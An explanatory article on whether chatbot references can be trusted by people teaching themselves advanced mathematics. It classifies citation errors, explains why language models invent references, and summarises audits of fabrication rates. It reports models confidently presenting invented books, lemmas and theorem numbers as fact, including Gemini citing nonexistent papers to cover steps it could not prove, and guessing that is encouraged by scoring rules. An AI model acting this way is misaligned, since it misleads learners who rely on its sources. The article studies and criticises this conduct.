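# The reliability of chatbot references for teaching oneself advanced mathematics

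## What does a mathematical reference have to get right?

People who study advanced mathematics without a teacher can ask a chatbot for textbooks, papers or the source of a theorem. Some of the references they get are to works that do not exist, and others are to real works that do not contain the result. In 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, msravi, a user of the forum Hacker News, asked it for references on "the mathematical properties of lists" and got five titles, each with an author and a web link. msravi reported in *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* that none of the five existed. The first, *Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists*, was attributed to Peter J. Cameron, a mathematician whose online list of publications has no such book. The link for the last, *Mathematics of Lists and Trees*, opened a paper on "Grain mixes for subgrade layers".

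Google had turned up little, so msravi was pleased at first with the chatbot's answer, which included two links that began with the addresses of Cambridge University Press and Springer. Another user who typed the same question got no titles, only a statement that the model had no access to academic references and a short explanation of what a list is. The AI Incident Database (2022), a public collection of reports on AI failures, archived the post under its original title.

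### From memory or from a search

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. To write an answer, the model estimates which word or fragment of a word is likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats. When it answers from memory, meaning that it neither searches the web nor reads a document the user has supplied, it produces titles, authors' names and web addresses the same way it produces any other words, without looking them up in a catalogue. A commenter under msravi's post contrasted language models with search engines, which find entries in a database.

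When a chatbot uses web search, it sends a query to a search engine, and the model receives text from the resulting pages along with the user's question. The model can then copy a title from an existing page, but it still composes the answer by prediction, so it can copy incorrectly or attribute a statement to a real paper that doesn't contain it.

False output that a model presents as fact is usually called hallucination, and the term covers wrong sums as well as invented books. Invented books were fairly common in the early days of chatbots. In *Using Generative AI for Literature Searches and Scholarly Writing*, the mathematicians Schmidt and Meir (2023) tried the free version of ChatGPT on research-level questions and found that practically all of its references were fake. The fake titles closely followed the wording of the question.

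### A citation as part of a proof

A mathematical reference can replace part of a proof. An author who needs a known theorem cites an existing proof of it instead of writing one. The new proof then holds only if the cited theorem is true and applies to the case at hand.

In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) write that they know mathematicians who want to understand every proof their papers depend on and will re-prove even classical statements, and many others who take published results as "black boxes". For the second group, correctness depends on how well referees examined the cited paper, the papers it cites, and so on. Checking a proof oneself is sometimes impractical. Geist and colleagues quote the mathematician Thomas Hales, who would have felt fortunate to work through the 1,728-page proof of one fundamental theorem in a year.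 Many mathematicians are stricter about trusting a proof unread and want several experts to have checked it first, as Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen report in *The role of testimony in mathematics*.

A reference can correctly identify where a claim appears even if the claim is false. Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, discovered around 2000 that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. Groups of mathematicians had been studying the paper in seminars and using it since 1993, and none had noticed. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough for the applications. The magazine Nautilus quotes Voevodsky's conclusion that a hard technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail". Another of his papers has a more serious error. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky carries a warning that Carlos Simpson showed the paper's main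 theorem to be false. A student could cite that paper accurately and still end up with a broken argument.

References also give credit, which *Matlas* (2026), a paper on a search engine for mathematical statements, cites as one reason to find a theorem's origin. They also show what is already known. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints (papers posted online before journal publication), 2.5% of which were withdrawn because earlier literature already contained the results. For someone learning alone, the most obvious use of a reference is to find where to read the proof.

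### Five requirements

The table uses an invented textbook to separate the ways a reference can fail. Suppose that Ida Lindqvist's *Functions on an Interval* (1998) proves, as Theorem 5.3, that a continuous function on a closed and bounded interval has a largest value. The theorem is real, but the author and all the examples in the table are also invented.

| What has to be right | Name of the error | Invented example |
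|---|---|---|
| Existence: somebody wrote the work | Fabricated reference | A chatbot recommends Lindqvist's *Maxima for Beginners* (2003), a book she never wrote |
| Details: authors, title, year, journal or publisher | Corrupted reference | It gives *Functions on an Interval* with the author "Lindgren" and the year 1989 |
| Locator: the theorem number, section or page that says where in the work the result stands | Wrong locator | It sends the reader to Theorem 5.8 |
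| Content: the work contains the statement | Misattributed result | It credits the book with the theorem that polynomials approximate every such function as closely as one likes, which is true but appears nowhere in the book |
| Hypotheses: the theorem's conditions hold where the reader uses it | Misapplied theorem | It applies Theorem 5.3 to f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, where the values approach 1 and never reach it |

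It can be hard to tell a fabricated reference from a corrupted one. Another commenter under msravi's post had asked ChatGPT for books on urban history and got *The City: A Global History* with Thomas Kaufmann as its author. The book exists, but Joel Kotkin wrote it. The title is enough to identify it, so the reference is corrupted. If the title had also been slightly wrong, two careful people might have classified the reference differently. Such decisions affect any fabrication rate, which is the share of references in a set that are fabricated, so the set always needs to be stated. The rate was five out of five for msravi's titles, while the user who got a refusal to the same question had no references to count.

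A chatbot can find the right theorem but give the wrong number for it. This happened occasionally when Alexander and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini, both with web search, to find particular theorems. The researchers counted such an answer as finding the paper but not the theorem. That seems fair, since the reader has the right paper but still has to search it for the theorem.

Errors of content are harder to spot, because the cited work exists and its details are correct. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that writes research-level proofs, lists several kinds of bad citation produced by strong models: made-up theorem numbers and web addresses, results credited to the wrong source, and statements that do not appear in the cited work. A proof that relies on one of these can look sound. The paper also describes models writing "clearly" or "it is straightforward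 to verify" at the difficult step of a proof, which leaves the reader with a nontrivial claim that has neither a proof nor a source to check.

A printed theorem may not list all its hypotheses. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, took the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal and rewrote the statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In 7 of the 50 papers, a missing hypothesis made the theorem false as printed. Nearly all of these gaps were trivial. One theorem, for instance, sets an upper bound on a number strictly between 0 and 1, and the bound contains the logarithm of a whole number ℓ as a factor. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero and the inequality fails, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2, which the paper does not state. Browning and colleagues also found authors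 relying on unstated conventions, such as which of several meanings of "solution" applies to a differential equation. Specialists fill in such details from habit, but a newcomer has not yet formed that habit and may use a theorem where it does not hold.

### What a self-taught reader asks for

When a reader asks for a first textbook, the reference has the least to get right. The book has to exist, and the details have to be accurate enough to find it. The edition also has to be right if the reader plans to follow someone else's course notes. Theorem numbers hardly matter at this stage.

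A reader looking for a paper's prerequisites depends much more on the content of a reference. A book on differential equations is little help if it covers only classical solutions and the paper works with weak ones, which need not have all the derivatives that appear in the equation. This reader needs to check a chapter or a definition more often than a single theorem, and a locator that names the right chapter can save weeks.

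A reference for a "well-known" fact has the most to get right. A reader who meets a phrase like "it is well known that" wants the proof, so the locator and content must be correct, and the hypotheses must match the setting in which the phrase occurred. Such facts often appear in auxiliary lemmas deep inside a paper. Alexander and colleagues point out that Google and chatbots with search are poor at finding these lemmas because they rely heavily on titles and abstracts.

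For recent results, existence and details again matter most, but for a different reason. A model's training text ends at some date, so a model answering from memory has no information about later work. An author may also post a corrected version of a recent paper in which Theorem 3 has become Theorem 4 or gained an extra hypothesis, so the version is one of the details to get right.

### arXiv, zbMATH Open and MathSciNet

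Much new mathematics appears first on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post their papers. Alexander and colleagues count more than 690,000 mathematics papers there. Volunteer moderators check that a submission belongs to its subject and has some scholarly value, but arXiv does no peer review, so finding a paper there confirms that it exists but not that it is correct.

The other two are bibliographic databases, which are searchable catalogues of published work. zbMATH Open grew out of a reviewing journal that Otto Neugebauer and Richard Courant founded in 1931, and it has been free to use since 2021 (Deb, Beckenbach and colleagues, 2024, *An Overview of zbMATH Open Digital Library*). *zbMATH Open* (Schlitzer, 2025) describes the database as having around 5 million entries with reviews or abstracts, including some 200,000 books, and complete coverage from 1868. MathSciNet, from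 the American Mathematical Society, charges for access, so many people outside a university will not have it.

A learner also needs to know what a database leaves out. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Mathematical Reviews Editorial Statement*, MathSciNet covers research articles, research books and advanced textbooks, but ordinarily omits elementary works and articles that have not been refereed. An introductory book on proofs or a recent preprint may therefore be real even if MathSciNet doesn't list it. Researchers use both databases largely to follow citations from paper to paper and to copy reliable bibliographic data, according to RNBM, a French network of mathematics libraries. Such data can confirm that a work exists and that its bibliographic details are correct. A review may give some idea of the content, but the reader needs the work itself to check a result's exact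 statement, number and hypotheses.

### An early test of ChatGPT as a lookup tool

People have hoped to use chatbots for some of this looking up almost since ChatGPT was released. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) put 709 prompts to two January 2023 versions of ChatGPT and a subset of 170 to the newer GPT-4, and experts rated the answers from 1 to 5. The earlier January version averaged 3.20 and did badly on graduate-level proofs. On one exercise from a functional analysis textbook, the later January version wrongly answered that the sum of two compact sets need not be compact. Its counterexample was a filled-in square with its edges, which is compact, since in the plane compact means closed and bounded. ChatGPT did better at stating facts, and Frieder and colleagues concluded that its most successful use was as a mathematical search engine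 and knowledge base.

That finding does not apply to references. The lookup prompts asked for definitions, the names of objects from their descriptions, and proof outlines of well-known theorems, but not for sources. Frieder and colleagues also had in mind a user proficient enough to judge the output, unlike someone new to a subject. They noted that the models almost never expressed uncertainty, even when completely wrong.

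The models have since become much better at mathematics than that. By October 2026, AI systems had supplied computer-checked proofs for 40 of Browning and colleagues' 50 *Annals* theorems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. A false reference is therefore poor evidence that a model is weak at mathematics. For example, An and colleagues' system solved five open research problems, but without a separate citation check, the models behind it often cited theorems that their sources did not contain.

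## Why do chatbots invent references?

A chatbot answering from memory writes a reference as it writes any other text. Each piece only has to be likely to follow the ones before it, and the work doesn't have to exist. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) gives an example from marketing. When Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers, it cited a nonexistent 2010 article by four authors, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a volume, an issue and page numbers. The first two surnames, Chitturi and Raghunathan, belong to real co-authors of a paper on product preferences, though the initials are wrong. "RFM and CLV:" begins the title of a real paper by three other people, and the journal is also real.

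The model probably built this reference roughly as follows. In a reply about marketing research, a reference is likely to begin with a marketing researcher's surname, here "Chitturi". "Raghunathan" is likely to follow because the two names appear side by side in the training text. A title comes after the names and the year, and the question makes "RFM" a likely first word. The model has now joined the names from one paper to the title of another. It then adds a journal that suits the title and numbers of a plausible size. The format is perfect because references in the training text share it.

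Small chances of error also add up. If a model gets each of seven details (title, first author, co-authors, year, journal, volume and pages) right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, then only 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of its references are entirely correct. Real errors are not independent, since a model that has memorised a reference tends to get most of it right. Still, most of the details in a list can be correct even when few of its references are entirely correct.

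### Facts without a pattern

Language models rarely misspell words, yet they invent titles. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that models can learn spelling from many examples because it follows patterns, but they cannot learn arbitrary facts such as birthdays this way. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a model can learn only that it is one of 365 days.

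Titles are partly arbitrary, like birthdays, because a work's subject narrows down its title without determining it. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but a date one year late. DeepSeek gave a different title and attributed it to Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave another and attributed it to MIT in 2007. All three titles were plausible for a dissertation in the field.

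The paper also proves a lower limit on such errors. The limit applies to a model that has been trained on a large body of text but has not yet had the later training that turns it into a chatbot. For facts without a pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that occur once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The limit assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. If a birthday is missing from the training text, a calibrated model spreads its probability over the calendar, and 364 of the 365 days are wrong.

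That limit holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Real training text does contain mistakes, and models can repeat them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a classification called HALoGEN, which distinguishes errors of recall, errors copied from the training text, and inventions where the text held nothing relevant. Copied errors may become more common, because invented references are now being published. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an audit that found more than 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025.

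### Well-known works fare better

If chatbots reproduce frequently stated facts more easily, their references to famous papers should be more accurate. To test this, Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web access, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics and looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 identified a real paper but contained errors, and 17 were fabricated, matching no known paper.

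Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its details occur in the training text. Among references to real papers, the logarithm of the citation count had a correlation of 0.75 with the similarity of the generated reference to the true one, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. A fitted curve rises most steeply at about 90 citations. Niimi also proposes that above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduces references almost word for word. That threshold is rough, since all four of the faulty references that the paper prints beside the true ones belong to papers with more than 2,600 citations, including one with 12,218 and one with 19,612.

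Chatbots get some details of a reference right more often than others. In the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation count rose, while co-authors and journals were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. The year had no relation to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model picks a date typical of the topic. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for "recent" papers and contained a sample entry dated 2023. All four printed errors are also dated 2023.

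A paper's fame can also lead a chatbot to get its reference wrong. "Generative adversarial networks", by Ian Goodfellow and others, has 19,612 citations, and the same group had earlier published "Generative adversarial nets". GPT-4.1 produced the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi attributes the ending to survey articles with similar wording. "A Review and New Perspectives" is also the subtitle of a well-known paper on representation learning by Yoshua Bengio, one of Goodfellow's co-authors.

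Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 108,000 references on computer science topics from nine models whose weights anyone can download. References were wrong more often in longer lists. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, got 55% of titles right when it had to give five references and 34% when it had to give fifteen. Across the test, the first two references in a list were the most accurate. Models made the most mistakes in author lists, and none got as many as 14% of these right when giving fifteen references. This could be consistent with Niimi's result for first authors if most of the errors are in the co-authors' names. These models are smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, so the pattern is more informative about those chatbots than the percentages are.

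### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared three mental health topics: depression (well known), binge eating disorder (intermediate) and body dysmorphic disorder (least known). In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each disorder, one general and one on digital treatments, and asked for at least 20 references per review. Of the 176 references it gave, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated.

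| Topic | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review | Fabricated, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

The rate of invented references for depression differs greatly from the rates for binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder. The effect of specialisation is less clear. It raised the rate sharply for binge eating but lowered it for body dysmorphic disorder, and the overall difference could be chance. There was also only one generated review for each combination of disorder and level of specialisation. Errors within the same review may be related, but the statistical tests treat the references as independent,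 so they probably overstate how certain the differences are. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which covers neurocritical care, also reports differences between topics but treats them only as a hypothesis.

The number of references requested may matter too. Linardon and colleagues count about a dozen clinical trials of digital treatments for binge eating. GPT-4o supplied 24 references on that subject and fabricated 11. For body dysmorphic disorder, which has even fewer trials, it supplied only 17 and fabricated 4. A review can cite more than trials, but asking for 20 references on a small subject does encourage a chatbot to invent some.

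Familiarity also affected the accuracy of references to real works. For depression, 64% of these had no errors, against 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Some fabricated references had working links. GPT-4o attached 33 DOIs (permanent identifiers that link to publications) to fabricated references, and 21 of them led to real articles on unrelated subjects, much as msravi's link led to a paper on grain mixes.

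### What to expect in specialised mathematics

These experiments covered computer science and medicine, so applying them to mathematics is an inference. Chatbots should do well with standard textbooks, because course pages, forum answers and bibliographies mention them often, probably far more often than you would guess from their citation counts. But many of these textbooks share a title. Walter Rudin, Kôsaku Yosida and Peter Lax each wrote a book called *Functional Analysis*, so a chatbot could mix them up, as Niimi saw happen with famous papers.

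Chatbots will probably cite research papers less reliably the further a reader goes into a speciality. A paper that proves one estimate for one class of operators may have only a dozen citations, well below the 90 at which Niimi's curve is steepest. That exact figure may not hold in mathematics, since citation habits differ between fields, but chatbots should still be less reliable on papers with fewer citations.

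Old and non-English papers often have more than one correct reference. For example, the Russian journal *Uspekhi Matematicheskikh Nauk* appears in English translation as *Russian Mathematical Surveys*, with different page numbers. English texts also spell Chebyshev's name in several ways. Each form appears less often in the training text than a single form would, and a model can combine the journal from one with the pages from another.

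Theorem numbers are probably the least reliable detail in a chatbot's references. A theorem's number can't be worked out from its statement, and it may appear in only a few texts besides the paper itself. Those texts may give different numbers if the numbering changed between the preprint and the published version. A wrong number also looks normal. A chatbot is therefore more trustworthy when it suggests a first textbook than when it gives the number of a lemma.

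### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A model could avoid many of these errors by admitting that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, much as an exam without penalties encourages students to answer every question. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used tests that the paper examines, including two made up of mathematics problems, gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers compare their models on such tests, so a model that guesses looks better than an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

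A penalty for wrong answers can make "I don't know" a better response than a guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2 for the 75% case.) They want the main tests to adopt such penalties and state the threshold in the instructions.

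Their argument shows that guessing raises scores, but the paper includes no experiment showing that training a model under different scoring makes it guess less. It does show that asking a model not to guess may not be enough. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the question asked for a date only if the model knew it. Niimi likewise told GPT-4.1 to leave any uncertain detail blank, but most of the references still contained wrong details. Web search gives a model real titles to copy, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing.

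Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In late October 2026 the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 51% for GPT-6 Astra but below the 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

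These rates are shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. If a model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly, a rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers and 16 refusals, while a rate of 4% means one or two wrong answers. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. In early September, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The test questions are general and don't call for references, so 4% is not the rate at which a model fabricates references. But the spread in rates suggests that developers can reduce frequent guessing.

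The main AA-Omniscience score already penalises wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, and a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

### A citation in place of a proof

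When a chatbot cannot justify a step in a proof, it may guess at a citation to cover the gap. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. Four judges with olympiad experience graded each model's four attempts at every problem. The best model scored about 30%, though later models have scored much higher. Citing nonexistent sources was among the most frequent mistakes of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, especially on problems it could not solve.

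Problem 6 concerns m cupcakes in a circle and n people, each with their own scores for the cupcakes. Every person can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 to that person. The task is to prove that one can hand out the cupcakes so that everyone receives at least 1 by their own scores. In all four attempts, Gemini cited works that the judges could not find. In one attempt, it relied on a "Fair Partition Lemma", which it credited to either Lemma 7 of a 2021 paper with an emoji in its title or Theorem 2 of a 2019 paper.

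The lemma differs from the problem only in dropping the condition that the cupcakes in a group must be neighbours, so the problem would follow at once if the lemma were true. But the lemma is false for three or more people. In 2014 work on the fair division of indivisible goods, Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang showed that such a distribution need not exist. A student who accepted the citation would have skipped the entire difficulty of the problem and learned a false theorem.

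Petrov and colleagues suspect that Gemini was trained with internet access and that, without it, the model wrote a convincing citation where it would otherwise have searched. They did not test this. They also describe training that rewards a model for a correct final answer, whether or not the lemmas used along the way exist, which may be another cause. An and colleagues still found made-up theorem numbers and misattributed results in 2026, in the output of models much stronger at mathematics.

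### Questioning a model about its own references

It might be possible to catch invented references without looking them up, if they differ detectably from those the model has memorized. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then searched the web for each exact title to decide whether it existed. By this test, 46.8% of the titles from GPT-4, the strongest of the six, did not exist. The researchers then repeatedly asked the model that had produced each title whether the work existed, and asked it in three separate sessions who had written it. The second method borrows the detective's practice of interviewing witnesses separately and comparing their accounts.

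The model said yes when asked whether the invented title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but it named different people as the writers in different sessions. They included Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, who wrote a real book called *Communication Complexity and Applications*. With GPT-4, asking whether a title existed and asking who wrote it worked about equally well for telling real titles from invented ones. Given one of each, either method would rank the real one higher nearly nine times in ten. Both worked less well on the weakest models.

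Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. Hillier and Lieberman wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the invented title led to the same plausible names each time. An invented variation on a famous mathematics textbook would probably pass the test too. The opposite error occurs when a model produces a real title but cannot name who wrote it.

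Chen and colleagues looked inside a model for signs that a reference is invented. They fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained a simple classifier for each kind of detail, using the numbers the model computes as it processes that detail. Given a right and a wrong example of the same kind, such as two titles, a classifier would rank them correctly between 81% and 92% of the time. But a classifier trained on one kind of detail, such as titles, did little better than chance on any other, such as authors or years. This model, at least, seems to have no single internal signal that marks a reference as invented.

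They also altered the model directly. When they quadrupled the activity of 224 internal units associated with wrong titles, the share of correct titles fell from 76% to 5%. Switching the same units off raised it from 76% to 83%, a gain of six or seven references in a test of about 100. Across all the details, switching off the selected units did better than switching off random ones, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can't access these internal numbers and can only question the model, as Agrawal and colleagues did.

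## How often are the references invented?

Researchers can measure how often references are invented by asking chatbots for references and checking them, or by checking the reference lists of finished papers. The rates from these two methods differ by a factor of more than twenty. When ten models answered from memory in a 2026 test, between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references failed to match a real work closely enough. For papers on arXiv, the estimated rate in August 2025 is 0.39%.

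Both results can be right, because authors find most of their references without a chatbot and remove some of the false ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of the references in a set of draft papers came from chatbots, that 20% of those were fabricated, and that the authors caught half of the fabrications. Then about 0.5% of the published references would be fabricated. A learner who asks a chatbot what to read gets its suggestions before anyone has checked them, so the tests of chatbots are the better guide. The rate in finished papers matters when the learner uses a paper's bibliography.

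### Ten models answering from memory

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many fields, then looked for all 636 references in databases and on websites. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantial errors. This means that about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's cited real works and had no substantial errors.

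*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) used those figures as a baseline for a much larger audit of 69,557 references from ten models. The requests covered structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedical research, and AI, but not mathematics. Naser chose models that can answer without retrieving documents and queried them through their APIs, so the references came from what the models had learned in training. A program then looked up each reference in three large databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100. The rates that the paper emphasises count every score below 80 as a hallucination, while a second set counts only scores below 65.

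| Model | References | Score below 80 | Score below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
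| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten | 69,557 | 41.7% | 17.4% |

None of these is among the leading models of late 2026, and several are small, cheap versions of larger ones. Newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a much lower rate than GPT-4o-mini, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had a higher one than Haiku 3.5. In the two pairs that differ mainly in size (GPT-5-nano and mini, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick), the larger model had the lower rate.

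The two GPT-5 models also gave far fewer references in reply to the same requests. Of GPT-5-mini's 3,555 references, 3,149 scored 80 or more. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave nearly twice as many that scored this high (6,023), but also six times as many that scored below 80. A low rate of invented references may therefore come partly from giving fewer references, which suits a learner who wants three good books but not one who wants a full bibliography.

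### How the cutoff changes the rate

For most rows of the table, the choice of cutoff matters more than the choice of model. A reference can earn up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year. The title's points depend on what fraction of all the different words in the reference's title and the database's title appear in both.

Suppose the databases listed Ida Lindqvist's invented textbook as *Functions on an Interval: A First Course*, and a chatbot left out the subtitle. Four of the seven words match, so the title scores 34 points, and the correct author and year bring the total to 74. Under the higher cutoff, this usable reference would count as a hallucination. A reference with the exact title but the wrong authors and year would score 60 and fail both cutoffs, although the book exists and a reader could find it.

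Naser tested the scoring by having another model, with web search, look for 225 of the references. It found all 75 that had scored 80 or more, 71 of the 75 that had scored from 65 to 79, and 8 of the 75 that had scored lower. This check suggests that the higher rates, which Naser calls conservative, are overestimates, since nearly all the references scoring from 65 to 79 were to real works. If the sample is typical, the second model would be unable to confirm about 17% of all the references, close to the 17.4% in the last column.

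Even the 17% figure includes many borderline cases. Of the references that scored below 80, 31% scored from 50 to 64, which Naser describes as corrupted versions of real titles. Only 10.7% of them scored below 50, and these make up about 4.5% of all 69,557 references in the audit. The fabrication rate can therefore be 4.5%, 17% or 42%, depending on where one draws the line between a corrupted reference and a fabricated one.

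GPT-5-mini's rate depends less on the cutoff, because only 75 of its 406 low-scoring references were in the middle band. Of the 406, 37% were what Naser calls distant chimeras, with titles only loosely inspired by real work. That share was between 1% and 3% for most of the other models. GPT-5-mini made fewer errors, but a larger share of them were inventions, which a reader cannot fix by correcting a word or a date.

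### Differences between requests

Rates also varied between fields. With the cutoff at 80, they were 26.6% in AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this order to how much of each field's literature was in the training text. AI researchers post most of their papers free online, while much of structural engineering appears in subscription journals. This explanation agrees with the earlier evidence on familiar topics and much-cited papers, although the audit did not measure the training text.

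Every model did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The paper gives rates of 74.1% and 55.0%, respectively. Both are above the 41.7% for the whole audit, so they cannot be averages over the same references, and the direction of the difference is more informative than its size. That direction supports asking a chatbot for the classic treatments of a subject and looking elsewhere for recent papers.

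The models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any. Naser concludes that asking for references causes the models to invent them. That may be too strong for mathematics, because Gemini cited nonexistent papers in the olympiad proofs that Petrov and colleagues graded, although the task was only to prove a statement. Naser's program also counted a reference only if it had at least two of three features: an author with a year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers, so it would have missed a phrase such as "by Lemma 7 of Lindqvist".

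### The chance of a false reference in a list of ten

A learner usually asks for a list, and even a fairly low rate makes a completely sound list unlikely. If each reference is fabricated with probability p, independently of the others, then all ten are real with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. The list contains at least one fabrication with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

If each reference independently has probability p of being fabricated, the chance that a list of ten contains at least one fabrication is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. This is about 70% for GPT-5-mini (p = 11.4%) and over 99.9% for Haiku 4.5 (p = 56.8%). The lower cutoff, which is closer to what "fabricated" means, gives 62% and 92%, respectively. A list of ten contains on average about one fabrication for GPT-5-mini and between two and six for Haiku 4.5, depending on the cutoff.

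The formula, unlike the average, requires the references to be independent, and those in the same list probably are not. They share a topic, and a model with little information about that topic is likely to invent several of them, as GPT-4o did for the less familiar disorders in Linardon and colleagues' test.

In an extreme case, a model might never invent a reference on half of all topics and invent 22.8% of them on the other half. The average would still be 11.4%, but only 46% of ten-item lists would contain a fabrication. A learner who has had several good lists on linear algebra might then trust the chatbot on a narrower subject where nine lists in ten contain one.

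Variation within a list has the opposite effect, but a weaker one. Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list were the most accurate. If the first five of ten references were always real and the other five each had a 22.8% chance of being fabricated, the chance of at least one fabrication would be 73%, slightly more than the formula gives. So 70% is a rough guide for an average topic, and the true figure could be much lower for a familiar topic and much higher for an obscure one.

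Asking the same question again doesn't produce an independent list either. Naser made each request three times. References that appeared in only one of the three answers matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in two or three. Agreement between models was even more informative. Of the titles that at least three models gave, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those that only one model gave.

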